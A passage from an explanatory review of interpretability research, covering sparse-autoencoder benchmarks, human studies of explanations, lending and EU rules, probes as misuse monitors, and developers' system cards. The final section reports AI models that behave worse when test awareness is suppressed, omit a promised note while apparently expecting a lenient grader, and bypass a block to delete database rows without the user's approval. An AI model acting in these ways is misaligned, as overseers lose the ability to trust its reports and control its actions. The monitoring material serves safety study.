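The other part concerns variables in a proposed algorithm, such as the digit carried in an addition. A method has to find a piece of the activation that behaves like the variable, so that swapping that piece between two runs changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. The best method, distributed alignment search, learns the relevant directions from examples of what each swap should do. SAE features were no better than raw neurons.

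This result is stronger evidence against autoencoders than losing to a prompt, because they are designed to find meaningful internal parts. It does not count against mechanistic research in general, since the winning method, distributed alignment search, also tests a hypothesis by intervening inside the model. But that method requires a researcher to propose the algorithm first, which is the difficult step in a large model whose behaviour nobody understands.

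Most of these comparisons (AxBench, the two replies on SAE steering and the main probing results) used Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with autoencoders from another group, which makes it less likely that Gemma Scope alone caused the poor results. They also compared eight types of autoencoder released between 2023 and 2024. Newer types did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

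### The case for spending less

In a May 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are sceptical of mechanistic interpretability. They argue that networks are complex systems, made of huge numbers of parts with weak, nonlinear connections, and that scientists seldom explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped to develop. They would let some mechanistic work continue with fewer resources, on the assumption that it will fail.

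The comparison with weather supports only part of this. It is a reason not to study parts of a network that are too small, but it doesn't show that larger ones are impossible to find. Forecasters ignore molecules, but their programs still calculate how pressure, heat and moisture move between regions of the atmosphere, which is a mechanism at a larger scale. Mechanistic researchers can likewise choose larger parts, as Kästner and Crook suggest.

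Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured everything important, they reason, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

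This is a good argument against expecting a short account of a whole model, but nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Programmers maintain software with millions of lines of code by consulting the part they need, and people could use a long, searchable description of a network in the same way. The problem of rare cases is harder to answer, particularly as Korznikov and colleagues found that most autoencoders miss rare features. Representation engineering has this problem too, since a single direction for honesty also summarises many different cases.

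AxBench roughly tests their alternative, since it included linear artificial tomography, a technique from the original work on representation engineering. The technique scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, while autoencoders scored 0.695 and 0.165. Difference in means, which researchers in the same tradition also use, did better on both tasks but fell far short of prompting at steering. Representation engineering includes other techniques and has improved since, as has steering with autoencoders. Still, anyone who judges mechanistic research by its results in early 2025 should judge the recommended replacement the same way.

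Whether to cut funding depends on what the money would achieve elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't estimate what another year of mechanistic research would produce, or compare it with a year of other work, such as developing better safety tests. A poor record lowers the expected return, but deciding how far to cut spending requires such a comparison.

### Pragmatic work on proxy tasks

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a less drastic change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They no longer aim for complete reverse-engineering. They start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a proxy task with a measurable result. They try simple methods first, such as a prompt or a linear probe, and turn to more complicated tools only when those fail. They also allow some time for open-ended exploration, as long as they eventually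 put the findings to a practical test.

This strategy addresses the problem Kantamneni and colleagues ran into. Researchers had been improving autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, which can get better without making the features more useful. Interpretability scores have a similar weakness, because features from networks with random weights can score nearly as well. A test against a strong baseline is much harder to pass by accident. It also changes which internal methods look worthwhile, in part because a linear probe is simple enough to run on every message a model receives.

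The strategy's weakness is its choice of tasks. A proxy task needs a known answer today, which favours problems that people can already solve or create. Simpler methods may do better on these and then fail on the problem the proxy represents. For instance, an ordinary probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, and nobody can label examples of a danger that nobody has thought of. A group that follows the pragmatic approach might therefore drop a tool before the kind of problem that requires it appears.

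How often this happens is unclear, but researchers can reduce the risk by choosing harder proxies, such as audits of models with planted faults. Prompting tools still beat autoencoders in AuditBench, which uses such audits, so the advantage of cheap methods extends beyond tasks with labelled examples. A sensible pragmatist would keep adding tasks like these and retest the expensive tools as they improve.

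### The ambitious aim and sparse networks

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares pursuing it to debugging a program. A programmer can try changes until an error disappears, but one who understands the cause is more likely to fix it properly and to foresee related errors. Gao also argues that the ambitious programme does have feedback, because researchers can measure whether a proposed circuit is enough to perform a task and how small it is. He argues that circuits have become simpler and more faithful.

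His main evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI. They trained new language models in which most weights had to be zero, rather than looking for better parts in an ordinary model. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are fewer paths to follow. For each of a set of simple tasks, the team removed as many parts as they could without making the remaining circuit perform badly, replacing the removed parts' activations with averages.

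In one task, the model must close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the circuit detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The researchers could describe the whole circuit in these terms and check it by removing connections. Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

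Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. At the prices assumed earlier for Gemma Scope, training Gemma 2 9B would cost about $700,000. If the same ratio held at that size, which nobody knows, a weight-sparse model of equal ability would cost between $70 million and $700 million. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and simple circuits, but the team could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits interpretable.

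Training sparse models also addresses a different question from the one Kästner and Crook ask. Barez and colleagues class it as interpretability by design, because it produces a new network that is easier to explain and leaves existing networks as they are, so a company could not use it to find out why its current product misbehaves. The OpenAI team has tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that changes in the first have matching effects in the second, with promising but preliminary results. If the link is inaccurate, an explanation of the sparse model may be false of the ordinary one, a risk that autoencoders also carry.

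The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that a language model can learn to do simple tasks through circuits people can follow. This counts against the view that language models must be unintelligible at every level. It gives much less reason to expect understandable circuits for planning or deception in a model thousands of times larger, and no one has yet shown that the circuits help with a safety task.

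### What failure today says about the long term

Gao's programme can survive the defeats of 2025 because they concern one family of tools and a few uses. How much they should lower anyone's confidence depends on how likely the defeats were if the programme is on the right track. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might make probes only slightly better. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that autoencoders recover a model's real parts, and that SAE probes would bring no gain with probability 0.8 if they do and 0.95 if they don't. After seeing no gain, the chance becomes

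$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46.$$

These invented numbers show why a result can refute the claim that SAE probes are better detectors but barely affect the claim that the features are real. The benchmark on causal variables should change that person's confidence in the second claim more, because if autoencoders recovered a model's real parts, their features should usually beat raw neurons at isolating the variables the model computes with.

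A defence based on long-term benefits is reasonable only if some result could count against it. Smaller circuits are a sign of progress, but so was falling reconstruction error, which continued for years while the usefulness of autoencoders hardly changed. A more demanding test would be to plant the same hidden fault in a sparse model and an ordinary model of equal ability, and give both to investigators who don't know what it is. If they found the fault much more often in the sparse model, and also more often than prompting revealed it, that would help justify the extra computing. If they didn't, simpler circuits alone would be a poor reason to expect safer systems.

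## Experiments with people

Smaller circuits and better benchmark scores benefit people only if someone understands a model better or makes better decisions as a result. Researchers can test this by giving explanations to some people and not to others. The controlled experiments on output-explaining methods described here date mostly from 2018 to 2021 and used models that are simple by current standards, so they are better evidence of how people use explanations than of how well anyone can explain today's systems.

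### Predicting a model's answers

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave this test to 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. After studying the same examples again with explanations added, they repeated the test. In a second version, they saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the output after a given change to the input. Hase and Bansal balanced the examples between the network's correct and incorrect answers, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

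LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). On film reviews it added only 1 point. An explanation based on typical examples improved predictions about changed inputs by 9.5 points, but this method works only with a network built for the purpose. None of the other gains was statistically significant.

Both positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so on average one would look significant by chance, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for this. The students also took the test without explanations first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The negative results are uncertain too, because the interval for LIME on film reviews includes a gain of 10 points. A firmer finding is that the students' ratings of the explanations did not predict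 how much the explanations helped them, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it works.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger test of attribution maps, with 1,150 people recruited online. After screening, each of three tasks had about 240 participants, or 30 per condition. Each person saw at most one kind of map, so practice affected all groups equally. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images without maps. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image and don't depend on the network. The table gives accuracy after the last round.

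| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and Grad-CAM helped people notice this. The gains were smaller for leaves, which few participants could have classified on their own. In each of these two tasks, three of the six methods tested did significantly better than showing no map over the three rounds. No method helped with the foxes, where the network was wrong about half of the images shown.

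Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know which ear shape matters. As evidence, they report that maps were less useful when the regions highlighted for the two classes looked more alike. With only three tasks, something else about the foxes could explain the failure, but Ribeiro and colleagues had already described the same limit, writing that image patches can't explain a "retro" label.

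Colin and colleagues also scored each method's faithfulness by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Methods with better scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. A faithfulness score therefore can't replace a test with users, which Colin and colleagues say costs about $50 for each method and task.

### Reading the parts of a network

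Mechanistic researchers need to predict what a unit inside the network responds to. Olah's team began with the synthetic images that feature visualisation produces. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn from these images about InceptionV1, the network Olah's team studied. Participants looked at reference images for one unit (strictly, a feature map, which applies the same filter across the whole image) and chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

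The first experiment had only 10 participants, but each judged many units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that activate the unit, while guessing gives 50%. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew this kind of network.

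The simpler method therefore more than halved the errors. However, the test somewhat favours photographs, because people also had to judge photographs. If a unit responds to fur, its reference photographs will also contain animals, and a participant can choose the picture of an animal without learning that the unit responds to fur. The same confusion caused the "interpretability illusion" in BERT. Synthetic images may be better at separating fur from animals, but this experiment didn't test that. Borowski and colleagues also chose photographs with extremely high or low activations, so people would probably do worse on typical ones.

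Researchers also usually interpret sparse autoencoder features by looking at natural examples. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks each feature by how often a text classifier makes a given prediction or error when the feature is active. Five PhD students working on interpretability or explainability used it for 30 minutes to explore a news article classifier and then gave interviews.

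The students generally liked the rankings but often couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article's official label was wrong. Some also found features that they couldn't interpret or that responded differently to test phrases they typed in themselves. Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to improve the tool, so they had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the students understood the classifier better afterwards. The interviews revealed practical obstacles, but they can't show whether the students learned more from the features than they would have from the classifier's mistakes alone.

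### Making decisions with AI advice

People who use AI advice need to know when to reject it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices in New York. The advice came from a linear formula that used either two or eight features. Some people could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone who received advice saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

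In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at predicting the model, by about 0.9 standard deviations (this figure and the next two are converted from the published test statistics). But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although participants would have been more accurate, on average, if they had simply followed the model.

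The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it gave far too high a price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 when the team repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower prices. For a similar apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with a model.

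Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. When a note on the screen said that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. Both remedies are easy to apply and don't require a better explanation.

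This experiment tested a visible model, not an attribution method, but LIME's results are also weights on features. The formula was the model itself, so it was perfectly faithful, and better faithfulness couldn't have prevented the harm. Even a correct and complete mechanistic account might distract someone from an unusual case in the same way.

Explanations can also make people accept advice too readily. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which people did tasks from three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when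 the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team, so a person could gain just by agreeing with it more often.

A simple calculation shows how greater trust can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose the AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right with probability $q$. If the user accepts right advice with probability $r$ and wrong advice with probability $w$, their accuracy is

$$A = qr + (1-q)(1-w).$$

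Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 90% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. The user's accuracy is $0.72 + 0.10 = 82\%$. If an explanation raises these acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, accuracy is $0.76 + 0.06$, which is still 82%. But the user now accepts 70% of the AI's mistakes instead of 50%, which is worse if those mistakes are especially harmful. A study that reports only overall accuracy would not show this.

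More recent work is less uniformly negative. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies, one on spotting deceptive texts and the other on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In the deception study, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper also estimates that an ideal user could improve accuracy by roughly 10% in one study and 15% in the other, compared with having the AI's prediction alone. Most of this gain would come from helping people use the information in the text itself. This fits Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations rarely make people and AI together better than either alone, and help mainly when they let a person check the AI's answer.

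### Teaching grandmasters

Researchers can also try to teach people something that a model has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. They compared the sequences of moves it preferred with inferior ones it had considered. For each concept, they looked for a direction $v$ in its activations, with few nonzero entries, such that

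$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along the preferred and the inferior sequence. They then found other positions where the same direction separated good moves from worse ones.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its example positions taught an earlier version of AlphaZero to do better on new examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because activation patterns from human games could represent those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

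Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
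| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before teaching and 47% after. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for these counts. Even with an error of 0.32, the gain would be hard to attribute to chance alone.

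The cause of the improvement is harder to establish because the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept. The scores may also miss some learning. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) mention that players often noted AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one.

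The experiment also doesn't show how much the work on activations contributed. The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, never a concept vector or a description of a concept. Schut and colleagues had already narrowed the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves, which can be found from the program's moves alone. If a second group of players had studied a random selection of those positions, the difference between the groups would have shown what the concept vectors added. The team ran a similar comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from a concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Even without a control group, the study is the best evidence here for Kästner and Crook's claim that people can learn from what a network has discovered.

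### Experts and public trust

None of these experiments gave people a circuit and tested what they could do with it. This gap matters less for laypeople. Kästner and Crook expect experts to use mechanistic findings and everyone else to benefit from the results. Engineers might be able to use a circuit diagram to make a lending system safer even if loan applicants couldn't follow it. The relevant trials would give experts the same task with and without mechanistic tools, and the audits of models with hidden faults come closest to this.

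Kästner and Crook's claim that expert understanding supports public trust is about laypeople, and none of these experiments tests it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did ask people how confident they were in the model's predictions. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula reported slightly more confidence than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That difference was not significant when the team repeated the experiment. Even in the first experiment, the more confident group didn't follow the model's advice any more closely, so what people say about trust is weak evidence of what they will do.

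To test the claim, researchers could tell one group of laypeople that experts can explain about 1% of a system, as with the curve circuit, and tell another group about a simpler system that experts understand almost completely. Neither group would see a circuit. Each group would then use its system for the same task, and both systems would give the same advice, including the same mistakes. If the second group relied on the advice more and still caught as many mistakes, expert understanding would be giving people a reason to trust the system without making them careless. If both groups trusted their systems equally, news of mechanistic research could reassure the public however little the researchers had explained.

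## Use in practice, law and science

The evidence from practice consists mostly of surveys, published cases and companies' accounts of their own products. It shows what organisations do with explanations better than it shows how well the explanations work, because hardly anyone outside experiments compares users who receive an explanation with users who don't.

### Who uses explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Most explanations went to the organisations' own engineers, who used them to debug models, and few reached the people affected by the models' decisions. Feature attribution was the most common kind, usually in the form of Shapley values.

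Attribution has since become routine in at least one industry. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of the firms that used AI reported using some explainability method. The most common were feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). Yet 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had supplied the models. In a McKinsey survey from the same year, 40% of respondents named explainability as a risk of generative AI, while 17% said they were working to reduce that risk.

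These surveys rely on self-reporting by firms and didn't measure whether explanations changed any decisions. They do show that attribution is easy enough to use for firms to adopt it widely, which is an advantage over reverse-engineering, although firms also adopt methods to satisfy auditors.

### A source tag on horse photographs

The best-known success of an output-explaining method involved a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs, that recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network did. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps of the classifier's decisions. Many of the heatmaps for horses highlighted a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. The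 classifier no longer detected a horse when the team removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it.

Ordinary testing had missed this because the test photographs had the same tag. The case is convincing because the team checked the heatmaps by altering the images. They also wrote software that sorts heatmaps into groups, so that a person can look at a few typical maps instead of thousands.

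The horse example was a favourable case, though, because the tag was visible in the images and obviously had nothing to do with horses. Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with the hospital tag showed that maps help much less when either condition fails. The classifier was also of an older type than neural networks. No product depended on it, and the finding gave researchers a reason to clean a dataset.

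*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did very well on images from the sources used in training and much worse on images from elsewhere. Attribution maps helped to explain why, since they often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image instead of the lungs. A hospital could have rejected the networks on the poor results alone, so the maps were more useful to developers trying to build a better one.

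Explanations may not protect patients once a faulty model is in use. In a 2023 experiment in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with heatmaps that could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

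### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders had to explain refusals long before neural networks were common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt.

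For scoring systems that award points, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender reports the factors on which the applicant's points $s_i$ fall furthest below an average $\bar{s}_i$. The average is taken over either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. This is a form of feature attribution. When a score is a plain sum of points, the Shapley value of a factor relative to the same group is exactly $s_i - \bar{s}_i$, because no factor's points depend on the others.

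The choice of baseline matters here as it does for any attribution. In this invented example, the two averages lead to different reasons:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 28 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The applicant's main shortfall is credit history when compared with people who just passed (15 points, against 10 for income), but income when compared with everyone (25 points, against 18 for credit history). The lender may send either reason, and the applicant won't know that the other was available.

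Reverse-engineering would add little to such a notice. A lender with a complete account of its network would still have to reduce it to a few factors and choose a baseline to determine which ones mattered most. A counterfactual might be more useful to the applicant, as Wachter and colleagues argue, but the regulation doesn't require one.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Two articles of the AI Act call for different kinds of understanding. Under Article 86, people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, such as one that scores credit or screens job applicants, can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 concerns human oversight, and Kästner and Crook base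 much of their argument on it.

| | Article 86 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The organisation using the system | Mainly the company that designs it |
| Who needs to understand | The affected person | The people overseeing the system |
| What they need to understand | One decision | Capacities, limitations and anomalies |
| Nearest approach | Attribution or counterfactual, with an account of the procedure | Testing and monitoring, perhaps with mechanistic evidence |

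An output-explaining method could supply part of what Article 86 requires, and a court ruling suggests the same is true of the General Data Protection Regulation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), which concerned an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that giving the person a complex formula is not enough, but that telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court also wanted people to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied, so a plausible explanation that misrepresents the model would not be enough.

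Neither approach provides everything Article 86 requires, because "the role of the system" includes what people did with its output. If a bank employee overruled the model and refused a loan, studying the model will not explain the refusal.

Article 14 is broader, but it does not mention reverse-engineering. Designers must enable overseers to interpret outputs correctly, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines, and disregard or stop the system when necessary. The measures should be proportionate to the risk. A company could try to meet these demands with thorough tests, clear documentation and trained staff. Mechanistic work could help by revealing a limitation that tests had missed, as Kästner and Crook believe it did for CLIP, but the company would not have to explain the whole network first. Attribution might work against the article's purpose, since people who saw a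 model's formula became less likely to notice its worst mistakes.

There is no enforcement record to show how much explanation is enough. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates cover Article 14. It is less certain when people can start to use Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but applies only to systems that the postponed rules class as high-risk.

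### Probes as misuse monitors

Probes, which read a model's internal activations and are much simpler than circuit diagrams, have already changed at least one product. AI companies want to stop people from using their models for cyberattacks or weapons. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this may double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations that the first model has already calculated.

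*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on this work for the monitors it has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The table compares one of the probes with language models prompted to do the same job. The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because nearly all users are harmless.

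| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms on short ordinary prompts | Very long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.06% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.42% | 20.85% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.41% | 27.41% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 99.13% | 63.32% |

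The selected probe came close to the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. By these figures it was slightly worse than two of the three language models, although Kramár and colleagues call it better than language models in one caption. It also missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, so a company more worried about missed attacks than about annoyed users might prefer Flash.

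The simple probe failed on long prompts for a reason that arithmetic makes plain. It averages a score over all $n$ tokens. If $m$ harmful tokens score $a$ and the rest score $b$, the average is

$$b + \frac{m}{n}(a - b).$$

If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they move the average score by only one nine-thousandth of the difference between harmful and harmless scores. The selected probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which doesn't shrink as the prompt grows. However, a longer prompt also contains more harmless passages that could score high. One probe that relied on maximum scores missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

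Combining the two kinds of classifier worked best. Sending the probe's least certain 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlapped. None of the classifiers stopped attackers who adapted their prompts to get past it.

Anthropic has built a similar system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) began with a language model that reads both sides of each conversation. Adding a smaller model to screen conversations first, along with other improvements, cut computing by a factor of 5.4. Using a probe for the first screening and a second probe alongside the language model for the final judgement cut it by a further factor of 8, or more than 40 in total. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

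The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a month of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues measured the new rate in a shadow deployment, where a system normally scores conversations without blocking any. Even at this low rate, if one exchange in 100,000 were an attack and the system caught every one, it would flag about 50 harmless exchanges for each attack.

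A good score on a test set doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be useful as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a monitor that separated two sets of conversations almost perfectly (0.998, where guessing gives 0.5) but may have done so without identifying the malicious content. It also cites a case where acting on a fairly accurate monitor's alarms made an AI agent less successful at its tasks.

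These products use probes mainly because they take little compute. In an early test reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found them comparable to medium-sized language models at spotting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The paper leaves open whether any dangerous state shows up only in the activations. Anthropic reports, however, that its probes and its language model made different mistakes, so the probes added some information as well as saving compute.

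A developer can train a probe to detect attacks from a model's activations without knowing how the model recognises them. The probe's success shows that the activations contain useful information, but gives no reason to think that fully explaining the model's circuits would be worthwhile.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

More ambitious uses appear in system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model. Developers mainly want to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. For the September 2025 system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations that seemed to mark a situation as a test and checked whether the model's behaviour got worse.

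They did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, notably cooperation with misuse. The company concluded that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than tests had suggested. It also offered an innocent explanation, which is that checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model recognises a suspicious request, and the model would do that in real use too.

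This result was a reason to put less trust in a reassuring test score. Testers can also address the problem by making tests more realistic, but that has limits. When the UK AI Security Institute tried this with Claude Opus 5, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs of one evaluation. But when the institute asked it directly, the model could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use.

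Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words. An AI investigator used these descriptions to look for unwritten reasoning in conversations that other monitors had already flagged. In one conversation, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but then left out the note. The descriptions of its activations at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another, the model bypassed a block and deleted rows from a database, and the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved, though the user had not.

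If the descriptions are accurate, they distinguish a careless model from one that cuts corners when it expects not to be caught, and developers would need different remedies for the two. But researchers had no known answer to check the descriptions against, unlike the teams that looked for a hidden objective Anthropic had planted. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of this kind seldom contained the actual cause of a behaviour. The activations also came from an early version of the model, and monitors had already flagged problems in these conversations without examining the model's internals.

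It is hard to find a decision that interpretability evidence changed. The part of the Opus 5 card on model internals mentions none. Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated the earlier Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, but still released it to selected users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did raise the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". The reason it gave was recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which people had learned of from what the models did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

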